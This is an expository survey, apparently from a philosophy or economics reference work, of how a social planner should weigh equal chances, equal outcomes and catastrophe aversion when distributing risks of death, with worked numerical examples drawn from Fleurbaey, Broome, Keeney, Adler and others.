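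Gajdos and colleagues object that scores for individual risks and for the number of deaths leave out who dies with whom. They describe two plans for rescuing five people from a sinking boat. Under both plans, there is a 1/2 chance that nobody dies, a 1/4 chance that one person dies and a 1/4 chance that three die. Each person's risk of death is also the same under both plans. But under one plan, the first passenger has a 1/4 chance of dying alone. Under the other, he could die only with others, and two other passengers each have a 1/8 chance of dying alone. If people care whether they die alone or with others, a planner should be able to prefer one of the plans, but the separate scores make her indifferent.

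### Adding up a function of each person's chance

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The "ex ante" version applies this to people's expected well-being. As Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, write it, the value of a policy is

$$W = \sum_i g(U_i),$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s expected utility and $g$ is increasing and concave. If people are alike except in their risks, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, then $U_i$ is simply person $i$'s chance of surviving.

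If $g$ is the square root, risks of 0.1 each score $2\sqrt{0.9}$, or 1.897, and risks of 0.2 and 0 score $\sqrt{0.8} + 1$, or 1.894, so the planner prefers the equal split. The formula contains only individual chances, so the equal split scores 1.897 whether the deaths are independent, always happen together or never do. Similarly, prospects A, B and C, in which 100 people each have a 1 in 100 risk, all score 99.50. A prospect in which one named person will die and the other 99 are safe scores 99. The planner therefore has a preference for risk equity and is neutral about catastrophe.

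If all the available policies have independent risks, the planner's preference for equal chances will tend to bring a more spread-out total. Adler and colleagues call her catastrophe-prone under that restriction, but this goes too far if it means that she always prefers the more spread-out total. Independent risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 give a more spread-out total than independent risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A planner who uses the square root prefers the first set. One who uses $g(s) = -1/s^2$, which gives more priority to the person with the worst chance, scores the first set −9.375 and the second −9, so she prefers the second.

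The concave function also makes a given reduction in risk worth more to people in greater danger. If the function is the square root, the same small increase in the chance of survival is worth about 41% more for someone whose chance is 50% than for someone whose chance is 99%. Adler and colleagues point out that this implies a preference for rescuing identified victims, who will very probably die without help, over preventing the same number of deaths among people who each face a small risk.

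Adler and colleagues show that the planner always wants to equalise risks between two equally wealthy people, but not always between a rich person and a poor one, because the rich person may gain more from surviving. One exception is when $g$ is the logarithm and death has zero value regardless of what the person leaves to her heirs. Then $\log(s\,u) = \log s + \log u$, where $s$ is the chance of survival and $u$ is the utility of living with a given wealth, so wealth doesn't affect the value of changing $s$.

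The square-root planner would accept about 3% more expected deaths to replace risks of 0.2 and 0 with equal risks, as Keeney's planner did with the curve $-\sqrt{d}$. But to avoid the certain death of one named person while the other is safe, she would accept a risk of up to 0.75 for each, which raises expected deaths from 1 to 1.5. It is hard to believe that fairness justifies such an increase.

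Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that only a coin toss is fair, but that the planner should save the five directly because saving more people outweighs fairness. The square-root planner also prefers saving the five to tossing a coin, with a score of 5 against 4.24, but she prefers a weighted lottery to both. If she saves the five with probability $q$ and the one person otherwise, the score is $5\sqrt{q} + \sqrt{1-q}$. This is highest, at about 5.10, when $q = 25/26$. She gives the one person a 1 in 26 chance because the square root is extremely steep near zero. If the slope of $g$ at zero is at most five times its slope at one, she saves the five outright, as Broome recommends.

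### Repeating the lottery

If Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe, the square-root score is 1. It is also 1 if their positions are reversed. A coin toss between these two prospects scores $2\sqrt{0.5}$, or 1.414. This breaks the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good prospects is exactly as good as each of them.

Sarin reaches the same difficulty in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* and concludes that the planner must not take expected values of a score that includes equality of chances. Suppose she tries to measure how good it is for two people to have risks of 0.6 and 0.4. The standard method is to mix the most equal policy (risks of 1/2 and 1/2) with the least equal one (1 and 0), and ask what probability of the equal policy would make the mixture just as good. But a mixture with an 80% chance of the equal policy gives the two people overall risks of 0.6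 and 0.4, so to be consistent she must answer 80%, whatever she thinks about equality. Sarin therefore has her use the equality score only to rank complete prospects.

A ranking of complete prospects can still change as events unfold. Suppose the planner tosses the coin and it selects Ann. If the planner reapplies her formula to the current chances, the score is 1, and another toss would raise it to 1.414, so she wants to toss again. After the second toss selects someone, she wants a third. If each toss costs a little, she will keep paying and never reach a decision. Bovens traces a familiar version of the case to the economist Mark Machina, who imagined a mother with one indivisible good and two children. The child who loses the toss can point out that his mother preferred a toss to giving the good to his sister, and that she now faces the same choice again.

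The same habit can make the planner refuse useful information. Suppose that one of two people has a hidden heart defect that will certainly kill her without treatment, but nobody knows which one. The planner therefore assigns each a risk of 1/2, which gives a score of 1.414. A free test would identify the patient and let doctors reduce her risk from 1 to 0.9, but the score would then fall to $\sqrt{0.1} + 1$, or 1.316. If the planner judges the test by the score after it, she will refuse it, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of saving a life.

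The mother's natural reply is that the child has had his chance. In general, the planner can score the whole strategy at the start and then carry it out. One toss and two tosses both give Ann and Bob an overall risk of 1/2, so the second toss adds nothing. The heart test reduces each person's overall risk from 0.5 to 0.45, which raises the score to 1.483, and the planner accepts the test. This fits Keeney and Winkler's idea that an analysis of equal chances should consider decision strategies.

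But the planner has to let the past affect what she does now. Two planners may have the same options, with the same consequences from now on, and yet only one should toss a coin, because the other already has. Promises also give people reasons that depend on the past, so this isn't strange in itself. The harder problem is deciding how far back to look. If we go back far enough, perhaps anybody could have ended up living beside the power plant, and an official could claim that its neighbours had their fair chance in a lottery of birth. To reject that claim, the planner needs an account of which chances count. She might count only those that she or her institution gave people, but then she must also explain why she should reduce unequal risks that nobody imposed, such as flooding from a river that affects only one side of town.

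### Fairness as part of the outcome

Broome later defended another way of dealing with Diamond's example. "Ann dies after a fair draw" and "Ann dies because the planner chose her" can count as different outcomes, and the second is worse because she had no chance of surviving. Tossing the coin then gives a better outcome whichever way it lands, so preferring the toss doesn't violate the sure-thing principle. There is also no reason to repeat the toss, because Ann and Bob have already had a fair draw.

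On this account, the planner can keep maximizing expected utility. If she counts unfair treatment as being as bad as a tenth of a death, the coin toss has a utility of −1 and choosing a victim has a utility of −1.1. Her utility no longer depends only on the number of deaths, so Keeney's theorem doesn't apply, and her utility can also be concave in deaths.

One worry is that counting fairness as part of an outcome makes expected utility theory empty. If the planner can add any feature she likes to an outcome, no pattern of preferences can violate the axioms. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness seems to pass this test, unlike the colour of the coin, since a person who never had a chance has a complaint that the loser of a fair draw lacks.

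A more technical problem is that expected utility theory normally requires preferences over every possible mixture of outcomes. One such mixture gives "Ann dies after a fair draw" with certainty. But if Ann was certain to die, there was no fair draw, so the planner has to compare prospects that could not exist.

In the public risks that Keeney had in mind, unfairness is a matter of degree. Giving two people risks of death of 0.2 and 0 is less fair than giving them risks of 0.15 and 0.05, even if nobody dies in either case. To account for this, the planner also has to include everyone's original chances in the description of each outcome and decide how bad each degree of inequality is. She then faces the same questions about weights as a planner who scores equal chances separately, including how many additional deaths to accept for a fairer distribution.

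## The case for equal outcomes

In a 1968 paper on the value of life, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft. One is defective, but nobody knows which. In a passage that Rheinberger and Treich quote, Schelling advises the family to fly together. Assuming the defective aircraft will crash, flying together gives them a 3/4 chance of all arriving and a 1/4 chance of all dying. If they take one aircraft each, exactly one will die and the other three will mourn. Either way, each person's risk is 1/4 and the expected number of deaths is one.

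This is the choice between prospects A and C on a small scale, and here C looks better. But Schelling's reason is the harm of bereavement to survivors, and flying together doesn't always prevent it. Gajdos and colleagues remark that a child's parents should not die together and leave an orphan, so parents whose children stay at home have a reason to take separate aircraft. The US President and Vice President also fly separately, because the country needs one of them to survive. Putting four strangers on the same aircraft would spare their families little grief, since each leaves a different family behind. A planner who prefers a shared fate for strangers as well has to think that it is bad in itself for some people to die while others live.

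### Fleurbaey's criterion

Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (a 2009 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010) turns this thought into a rule for ranking policies. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual, unequal distribution. Economists call this level the equally distributed equivalent. The planner then multiplies each level by the probability of its outcome and adds up the results.

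Suppose that people who live have a welfare of 1 and people who die have a welfare of 0, and that the planner compares distributions by the average square root of welfare. If a share $s$ of the population survives, the average square root is $s$. It would also be $s$ if everybody had a welfare of $s^2$, so the outcome scores $s^2$. If half the population dies, the outcome scores 0.25, which is lower than the average welfare of 0.5 because the planner dislikes inequality.

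In prospect A, 99 of the 100 people always survive, so the score is 0.99², or 0.9801. In C, everybody survives with probability 0.99 and nobody survives otherwise, so the score is 0.99. B scores 0.9802. The planner therefore ranks C first and A last, which is catastrophe acceptance, without using Keeney's premise about equal chances. She has no concern for equal chances as such, so A still scores 0.9801 if she names the victim instead of holding a lottery. Fleurbaey answers objections to this with Broome's reply that any unfairness in the procedure belongs in the description of people's welfare.

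With the square root, a prospect's score is the probability that two people drawn at random, possibly the same person twice, both survive. In A, both draws must miss the victim, while in C a single event determines whether both survive. Other strictly concave functions give different scores, but each further death always lowers the score by less than the one before. The planner's utility over deaths is therefore convex, as in Keeney's theorem.

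### Why the planner should calculate this way

Fleurbaey derives the criterion from four conditions. The first is dominance, which means that the planner must not prefer one policy to another if she would judge its result to be worse whatever happens. The second applies when everyone is certain to end up as well off as everyone else. The population is then like one person taking a risk, so the planner should rank such policies by everyone's expected welfare. The third is that she prefers what is better for everyone when there is no risk, and the fourth is that her ranking is continuous.

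These conditions lead to the criterion in two steps. By dominance, the planner can replace each outcome with the equal distribution she considers just as good. Everybody then faces the same risk, so she can rank the policies by expected welfare.

The dominance condition excludes ex ante prioritarianism, which adds up a concave function of each person's expected welfare. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 2, and a policy will give one of them 4.1 and the other 0, depending on a coin toss. Each has an expected welfare of 2.05, so an ex ante prioritarian supports the policy. But if her concave function is the square root, she would judge either result worse than the present situation. Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in climate that will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones at the expense of the rest. Nobody's expected welfare has fallen, but the final distribution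 is certain to be much worse.

The condition about shared risks rules out a simpler way of caring about outcomes, which is to take the expected value of the average square root itself. Suppose a planner must choose between a gamble in which everyone lives or everyone dies, with equal chances, and an illness that is certain to leave everyone with a welfare of 0.3. The expected average square root is 0.5 for the gamble and 0.548 for the illness, so the planner would impose the illness. Yet everyone has a higher expected welfare under the gamble, and neither option involves any inequality. Fleurbaey thinks a concern for equality can't justify overriding people here.

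Converting the average square root back into a level of welfare solves this problem and also produces catastrophe acceptance. Without the conversion, A, B and C would all score 0.99.

### Giving up part of the Pareto principle

Applied to risks, the Pareto principle requires the planner to prefer a policy that gives everybody higher expected welfare. Fleurbaey keeps this principle when there is no risk and when everybody shares the same risk. He gives it up for policies that will leave some people better off than others.

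Suppose a coin toss will give either Ann or Bob a welfare of 4 and leave the other with 0. Each of them values the toss at 2, but the planner who uses the square root scores it at 1. She would rather give each of them 1.1 for certain, although both would choose the toss.

Fleurbaey defends the planner by asking what people would want if they knew more. The planner knows that the toss will produce one winner and one loser. She doesn't know which person will win, but that is irrelevant to an impartial judgment. If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would land, one of them would object to the toss. They both accept it only because neither knows the result, and Fleurbaey argues that informed preferences should take precedence over ignorant ones. Among informed preferences, an egalitarian gives priority to those of the person who is worse off. Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve later developed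 the argument as a principle that we should decide as we would with full information.

This argument works well for the coin toss, where the planner knows the final distribution under both options. It is less decisive for prospects A and C, because she doesn't know whether C will lead to the common disaster, and full information would not always favour C. If the disaster is not going to happen, the victim in A would prefer C and everyone else would be indifferent. If it is going to happen, 99 people would prefer A.

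To get from there to a preference for C, the planner has to use the condition about shared risks, which makes C as good as everyone having a welfare of 0.99 for certain. She then compares two distributions without any risk. In one, a hundred people each lose 1% of the value of a life, and in the other, one person loses everything. Many people would think the second is worse. But somebody who wants to avoid catastrophes can agree and still reject the condition about shared risks, because it treats a hundred people who might all die together like one person who might die.

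The planner also prefers C strongly enough to override everybody's interest in their own survival. She would switch to A only if the probability of the common disaster in C rose above 0.0199. If it is 0.015, she still chooses C, even though each of the hundred people has a lower risk of death in A.

### Does the planner welcome everyone dying together?

A planner who uses Fleurbaey's criterion never prefers more deaths for the sake of equality, because the score rises whenever anybody's welfare does. If 99 of the 100 people are certain to die, saving the last one makes their fates unequal but still raises the score from 0 to 0.0001. A planner who gives separate credit for equal outcomes can prefer more deaths. In Sarin's model for two people, she prefers two deaths to one if the weight on equal outcomes is more than three quarters of the weight on deaths.

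However, an increase of 0.0001 is very small. Preventing the only death in a population of 100 raises the score by 0.0199, 199 times as much. Adler and colleagues describe three people, Joe, Jane and Sally, and compare the value of saving Joe if the other two live with its value if they die. With the square root, Fleurbaey's planner values saving him five times as much if the others live as if they die. A catastrophe-averse planner values saving him more if they die.

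This can lead to choices that are hard to defend. Suppose that an island has 100 inhabitants and faces two equally likely accidents, one that would kill one person and one that would kill all 100. The planner can afford either to prevent the small accident or to build a shelter that would save 14 people in the large one. The shelter would raise the score of the large accident by 0.14², or 0.0196, so she prevents the small accident, which saves one person instead of 14.

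Rheinberger and Treich reach a related result in a model where everyone pays for measures that reduce the harm to each victim. A planner who accepts catastrophes spends less on these measures than one who simply adds up people's welfare. The measures do the most good when there are many victims, which is when the planner who accepts catastrophes gives less weight to additional harm.

Fleurbaey suspects that avoiding catastrophes seems attractive only because we worry that a disaster for one generation could prevent the next from existing. His planner counts future generations where they are relevant. Suppose 900 people will live on the island in the future, but only if somebody survives now, and the planner assigns them zero welfare if they never live. Under prospect A, one person out of 1,000 then dies, and A scores about 0.998. C still scores 0.99, so the planner prefers A.

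The reply explains why someone with her values might fear the end of a whole community. But she prefers A here because C now has a much larger expected loss, so the case no longer separates her attitude to catastrophe from her concern about expected loss. Fleurbaey's framework also has a fixed population, and it is controversial whether people who never live lose anything.

More inequality aversion makes the basic problem worse. The most extreme version of Fleurbaey's approach gives absolute priority to the expected welfare of whoever turns out to be worst off. When the only outcomes are life and death, that expected welfare is the probability that nobody dies, so the planner would accept a 98% chance of everybody dying to avoid the certain death of one person.

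### People who face no risk

The score also depends on people whom the decision does not affect. Suppose Bob has a welfare of 2 for certain, and Ann can exchange her 2 for an even chance of 4 or 0. Ann is indifferent and Bob has nothing at stake. Yet the planner scores the gamble at 1.71 and the present situation at 2, because the gamble will make Ann and Bob unequal. If Bob didn't exist, the planner would be indifferent too. Fleurbaey concedes that the argument from full information does not support the planner's preference here, since the planner learns almost nothing from Bob's presence about how Ann's gamble will end.

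The only people who face no risk are the dead. If the planner includes them, the welfare of past generations affects how she should manage future risks. If she leaves them out, her judgments can change just because some people die.

Fleurbaey considers a condition that would avoid this. When some people share a risk and everybody else's welfare is certain, the planner should follow the expected welfare of those who bear the risk. But a planner who cares about inequality can't satisfy both this condition and dominance. Suppose Bob has 2 for certain, and Ann has an even chance of 4.01 or 0.01. By the condition, this is better than 2 for both, because Ann's expected welfare is 2.01. And 2 for both is better than an even chance that both have 2.99 or both have 0.99, because each person's expected welfare would then be only 1.99. So the first prospect must be better than the last. But whichever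 way the chance falls, an egalitarian prefers the last prospect's outcome, which is more equal and has almost the same total, so by dominance the last prospect must be better than the first.

Fleurbaey proves that a planner who insists on both the condition and dominance must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected welfare. If she treats everyone alike, she must rank policies by expected deaths. He admits that this condition is harder to reject than the full Pareto principle.

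For life and death, the choice of population also determines how much the planner values a shared fate. If she counts only the 100 people at risk in A and C, moving from A to C is worth about half as much as preventing one death. If she counts a million people, including 999,900 who are safe, the move is worth about 0.00005 times as much as preventing one death. She then judges most ordinary hazards almost entirely by expected deaths, and accepts catastrophe most readily when the hazard threatens everybody.

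### Where equal chances and equal outcomes agree

Bovens and Fleurbaey classify ways of evaluating chances and ways of evaluating outcomes. They extend their results from the two-person case to larger groups and dependent risks, and study how planners with different objectives should allocate risk reductions.

A small example shows that dependence matters for such allocations. Two people have risks of 0.3 and 0.1, and the planner can reduce either risk by 0.1. If she cares about equal chances, she helps the person in greater danger. Here are the scores for Fleurbaey's planner with the square root.

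| How the deaths depend on each other | Help the person at 0.3 | Help the person at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| The safer person dies only if the other does | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| At most one of them can die | 0.775 | 0.775 |

She also helps the person in greater danger in the first two cases, but she does so because this makes it more likely that both survive. When at most one can die, the chance that both survive depends only on the sum of the risks, so she has no preference about whom she helps.

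Equality of risk and equality of outcomes can conflict when a policy changes both people's individual risks and how their deaths are correlated. Suppose two people each have a 0.2 risk of death, and at most one can die. This case scores 0.70. If their risks are instead 0.3 and 0.1, and the safer person dies only when the other does, the score is 0.75, so Fleurbaey's planner chooses the unequal risks.

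### Four concerns about the same risk

In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) uses contaminated food to separate the concerns a planner might have. Three people eat raw eggs or milk, and the expected number of deaths is one. Under a correlated risk, all three die with probability 1/3, and otherwise nobody does. Under an anti-correlated risk, exactly one person dies, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Under a focused risk, one particular person is certain to die, which is a stylised version of food that is dangerous only for the elderly. Regulation would prevent all the deaths, but its cost would leave everyone with a welfare of 2/3, the same as the average without it.

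For each concern, the planner replaces one ordinary average in her calculation with the squared average of square roots.

| Concern | Correlated | Anti-correlated | Focused | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | 2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Unequal chances | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Risk to each individual | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The first row is Fleurbaey's criterion. A planner with only this concern considers the correlated risk as good as regulation, so she has no reason to spend extra to prevent an outbreak that could kill everybody. The second row reverses her ranking of the three risks.

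If she has the first two concerns to the same degree, and applies the square root both within each outcome and across outcomes, all three unregulated risks score 4/9. Her dislike of inequality and her dislike of catastrophe cancel out, so she ranks the risks by expected deaths. Her attitude to catastrophe therefore depends on which dislike is stronger.

Bovens thinks this depends on what is at stake. The planner may care most about avoiding a catastrophe when the worst outcome is death, but more about inequality when it is poverty, say from medical bills. This distinction weakens the case for equal outcomes in public risk. Economic inequality is bad partly because poor people have to live alongside others who have much more, and the dead don't experience this. An egalitarian can still answer that the victim lost a whole life while others kept theirs, but this complaint would be no weaker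 if the others had died too.

Preferring a policy that is certain to kill a particular person, as in the last row, may look perverse. Bovens offers a case where this kind of preference seems more reasonable. If base-jumping and urban cycling cause the same number of deaths, the planner may invest in making cycling safer, even though each base-jumper runs a far higher risk. But the justification is that the base-jumpers chose their risk, and the table contains no information about choice.

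### How many people one dies with

People may also care about sharing their fate with others for reasons other than equality or the number of deaths. Gajdos and colleagues give the example of troops patrolling a dangerous area. If death is easier to face in company, it may be better to send them in groups, even if separate patrols would give every soldier the same risk and leave the probability of each possible death toll unchanged.

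In *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, Fishburn and Straffin state a condition that rules out this preference. It concerns two separate groups of equal size. A policy shifts some probability from the first group dying with one set of companions to its dying with another set, and shifts the same amount of probability the opposite way for the second group. The condition requires the planner to be indifferent to this change, which leaves every individual risk and the distribution of total deaths the same. Fishburn and Straffin show that, for a complete and continuous ranking, the condition is equivalent to caring only about individual risks and the distribution of total deaths.

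Gajdos and colleagues object to Fishburn and Straffin's condition, as they do to scoring chances and deaths separately. In one of their examples, a factory manager can choose between two shift schedules. Under the first, one worker has a 1/4 chance of dying alone in an accident, and nobody else can die alone. Under the second, that worker and another each have a 1/8 chance of dying alone. Each worker's overall risk of death and the distribution of total deaths are the same under both schedules, so Fishburn and Straffin's condition requires indifference. Gajdos and colleagues prefer the second schedule because it spreads the risk of dying alone more evenly.

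They therefore weaken the condition so that it applies only when the old and new companions are equal in number. The planner's ranking can then depend on each person's probability of dying alone, with one other person, with two others, and so on. For 100 people, she needs 9,901 numbers to describe a prospect, compared with 199 under Fishburn and Straffin's condition and more than 10³⁰ for a full description of who might die with whom.

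The proposal doesn't itself favour large disasters, because a planner may give weight to dying in company, to not dying in company, or to spreading either kind of risk evenly. The proposal also doesn't capture what mattered to Schelling's family, because the weaker condition treats dying with three relatives the same as dying with three strangers, and bereavement depends on that difference.

### How the welfare functions compare

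Adler and colleagues compare several ways of evaluating policies by risk equity and catastrophe aversion. The table assumes that people are equally wealthy. The column for risk equity also assumes that deaths are independent, which affects only the last two rows.

| Method | More equal individual risks | More spread-out death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected welfare | Indifferent | Indifferent |
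| Cost-benefit analysis | Favours | Indifferent |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | Favours | Indifferent |
| Expected sum of a concave function of welfare | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| The same, after a convex transformation | Favours | Favours |
| The same, after a concave transformation | Opposes | Opposes |

The first four methods are indifferent to catastrophe because they add up one number for each person, and that number depends only on the person's own prospects. Hammitt and Treich (2021) point out in *Fatality Risk Regulation* that in such sums, the value of changing one person's risk doesn't depend on the risks other people face. A planner who cares whether deaths happen together has to give up this separation between people, which is why bystanders affected the score in Ann and Bob's case.

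Fleurbaey's criterion belongs in the fifth row because it converts the sum back into an equal level of welfare, which is a convex transformation. The last two rows reproduce Keeney's conflict.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up how much money a policy is worth to each person. It favours equal risks because people who will probably die anyway have less use for their money, so they would pay more for the same reduction in risk. This reason has little to do with fairness.

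## Avoiding large losses or counting expected deaths only

Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who imagines three environmental problems that a government could eliminate. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people and otherwise kills nobody. The second has an even chance of killing 400 people or nobody. The third will certainly kill 200. All three have 200 expected deaths, so a planner who counts only expected deaths would pay the same to eliminate any of them. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

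A planner agrees with him if harm grows faster than the number of deaths on her utility function. The table gives each problem's expected harm on four curves, with the harm of 200 certain deaths set to 1.

| Harm of $d$ deaths | 1 in a million chance of 200 million | Even chance of 400 | 200 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d^2$ | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |
| $d^{1.1}$ | 4.0 | 1.07 | 1 |
| $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
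| $\sqrt{d}$ | 0.001 | 0.71 | 1 |

An exponent of 1.1 is enough to support Sunstein's priority, but the choice of exponent greatly affects how many certain deaths the planner would accept to remove the one in a million chance. She would accept about 700 with $d^{1.1}$ and 200,000 with $d^2$.

People who fear disasters often have a different comparison in mind, between deaths in one accident and deaths spread over many. Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train at Kaprun. In 2010, 552 people died on Austrian roads, and as Stefánsson remarks, few would call that a catastrophe. A utility function over total deaths cannot explain this contrast, because it assigns 155 deaths the same utility whether they happen in one crash or in a hundred. A planner with such a function may prefer a predictable total to an unpredictable one, but to think one crash worse than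 the same number of separate deaths, she has to care about how the deaths are grouped.

### People who could replace one another

In Stefánsson's example, a village would struggle to replace its two doctors, Ann and Bob. If a coin toss decides which of them dies, the village keeps one doctor, but if they either both live or both die, there is an even chance that it is left with none.

Flying the US President and Vice President separately follows the same reasoning. Suppose each flight has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. If they fly together, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100,000. If they fly separately, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the chance of losing exactly one of them is about 1 in 50,000 and the chance of losing both falls to 1 in 10 billion.

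These are good reasons to keep certain people apart, but they don't depend on the number of deaths. Losing two doctors is worse for the village than losing a doctor and a baker, yet a curve over the number of deaths gives both the same value. Suppose that three patients would die in a village without a doctor, and that either doctor could have saved them. If Ann and Bob face an even chance of both dying or both surviving, the expected number of deaths is 2.5. If a coin toss decides which one of them dies, the expected number is one. A planner who counts only expected deaths, including the patients', would choose the toss without needing a curve to protect the doctors.

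Large disasters can also overwhelm institutions. A hospital that can treat ten burn victims at once may save all of a hundred victims if they are spread over a year, but lose most of them if they arrive on the same night. If enough officials, engineers or farmers die together, others may die for lack of food or clean water. Sunstein's example is persuasive partly because it is hard to imagine the survivors carrying on normally after two-thirds of the country's population has died. But if 50 million of those survivors would die in the resulting collapse, the problem has 250 expected deaths, and a planner who counts deaths equally will also put it first.

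Extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Suppose that eight billion people are alive, and that 100 billion more will be born if at least 1% survive. A disaster that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion people. A disaster that kills everyone kills another 80 million and prevents 100 billion births. If lives that never begin count as losses, the last 1% matters far more than the first 99%. A smooth curve based only on deaths among the living would leave out this jump, but a planner who simply adds up lives, including future ones, would count it.

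### Why each death might count the same

Besides his theorem, Harsanyi supported utilitarianism with a thought experiment in which someone chooses for a society without knowing which member she will be, and with an equal chance of being any of them. If $n$ people are at risk, her chance of dying is the expected number of deaths divided by $n$, however the deaths are correlated. If she cares only about surviving, she will choose the policy with the fewest expected deaths.

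His theorem leads to the same neutrality more directly. It assumes that society is indifferent between prospects when all its members are. People who care only about their own survival are indifferent among prospects A, B and C, so this assumption alone rules out ranking A above C.

A planner with concave utility must reject this assumption, and she may also have to override what everyone prefers. If her utility is $-d^2$, prospect C has an expected utility of −100, while drawing lots to choose nine people who will certainly die has a utility of −81. She therefore prefers the lottery, even though it raises each person's risk of death from 1% to 9%, because it avoids a 1% chance that they all die together.

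Supporters of catastrophe aversion sometimes compare society to a person who takes precautions against ruin. The economist Martin Weitzman, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, likens a society paying to avoid its own destruction to a person paying to avoid her own death. But people are usually cautious about money because each dollar lost hurts more as they get poorer. When a hundred people die, each victim loses only her own life, and that loss is no greater for her because others died too.

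In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) points out that economists reach neutrality only by assuming that the people at risk care about nothing except their chances of survival and that nobody else would pay to protect them. Both assumptions are often false. People may care about how they die or what happens to their town, and their relatives may care what happens to them. Harsanyi's planner must include these preferences in people's utilities, so she is neutral about catastrophe only if the people she represents are. If they would each accept a slightly higher personal risk to preserve their community, she should let them.

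The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, whom Linnerooth-Buyer quotes, nevertheless think it more compelling that officials have a moral obligation "to save as many lives as possible". Linnerooth-Buyer replies that almost all public money could save lives if spent elsewhere, so a government that took this literally would have to cancel every programme that does not extend life. This is a fair objection to maximising lives saved at any cost, but it does not show that deaths should count for more when they happen together. A planner can give every death the same weight and still spend money on parks.

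### Estimating the indirect harms

Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1984) have a different objection to measuring an accident's social cost by a function of the number of deaths, $N$. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, they consider proposals to use $N^\alpha$, usually with $\alpha$ greater than one. They argue that no function of $N$ is adequate, because an accident's effects on society depend partly on what it signals about future trouble. A train crash may change little outside the victims' families if people already understand the risks of railways, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology may lead to years of fear, new regulation and closed plants.

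The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, so $N^\alpha$ is zero whatever the exponent, but it had an enormous effect on the American nuclear industry. Slovic and his colleagues conclude that analysts should model the important consequences of an accident in detail. Keeney takes a similar approach in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980), modeling the direct, personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society and then combining the two models.

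Analysts should count a later death as a harm of an accident only if the accident contributed to it. If an accident reveals a design flaw, the deaths that the flaw might later cause are not harms of that accident, and the warning may help engineers prevent them. But if frightened passengers switch from aircraft to cars and die on the road, the accident did contribute to their deaths.

Explicit estimates also make it easier to see what a premium for catastrophe covers. The American judge Richard Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. Rheinberger and Treich explain that he chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. At the roughly $8 million per life that the US Environmental Protection Agency used around 2015, the total would be $96 quadrillion. Posner's figure therefore includes a large premium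 for horror but no explicit value for future generations, which is one reason others consider it far too low.

Stefánsson thinks Keeney's definition of catastrophic risk is plausible only if "fatalities" can stand for something much broader, perhaps the total loss of welfare, because what makes a loss catastrophic is often how much it destabilises society or nature. But if that total already includes the collapse of hospitals and government, a planner can't use those harms to justify applying a concave curve to it, since that would count them twice.

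Nobody can estimate every consequence of a disaster that has never happened. A regulator might therefore reasonably use a mildly concave curve as a rough allowance for the consequences her analysts leave out. The allowance should vary from case to case, because a hundred deaths could end a village of 120 people but have little lasting effect on the institutions of a large city.

### Dooming one person

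A planner with concave utility prefers to concentrate independent risks, so she would rather doom Ann than give Ann and Bob independent risks of 1/2 each. With the utility function $-d^2$, she would still doom Ann even if Bob then had to bear a risk of up to 1/6, which would raise expected deaths from 1 to up to about 1.17.

If Ann and Bob are the village doctors, there is some reason to do this, since Bob's survival guarantees that the village has a doctor. If they are strangers in a large city, it is hard to see how the planner could justify it to Ann. The planner can't claim to be saving lives, and nobody benefits from the more predictable death toll the way the villagers benefit from having a doctor.

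Linnerooth-Buyer tries to separate catastrophe aversion from this consequence. She distinguishes aversion to large numbers of deaths from aversion to a single draw that settles everybody's fate. Suppose 1,000 people could each face an independent 1 in 1,000 risk, one event could kill them all with that probability, or two of them could each face an independent 1 in 2 risk. The curve $-d^2$ ranks the third option best. Someone who wants risks to be shared and objects to a collective draw would rank the first option best. Linnerooth-Buyer considers aversion to a single draw more ethically acceptable because it does not treat lives as more valuable when many people die at once. She accepts that it violates expected utility theory and questions whether the theory is the right standard.

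Another solution is to apply the curve to each accident instead of the yearly total. Suppose the harm of an accident that kills $d$ people is $d^2$, and the planner adds up the expected harm of all possible accidents. Ann's certain death has an expected harm of 1, and so do independent risks of 1/2 to Ann and Bob in separate accidents. An even chance of one accident that kills both has an expected harm of 2. This planner avoids large accidents without preferring Ann's certain death to the independent risks, and any separate weight on equal chances would make her choose the independent risks.

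She does have to decide what counts as one accident. Stefánsson discusses a decision to raise a speed limit, which leads to 155 more road deaths over four months. These could count as 155 small events or as one bad outcome of a single policy. Counting accidents separately also ignores part of the original reason for catastrophe aversion. If both doctors die in unrelated crashes on the same day, the village is as badly off as if they had died in the same crash.

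### Thresholds for catastrophe

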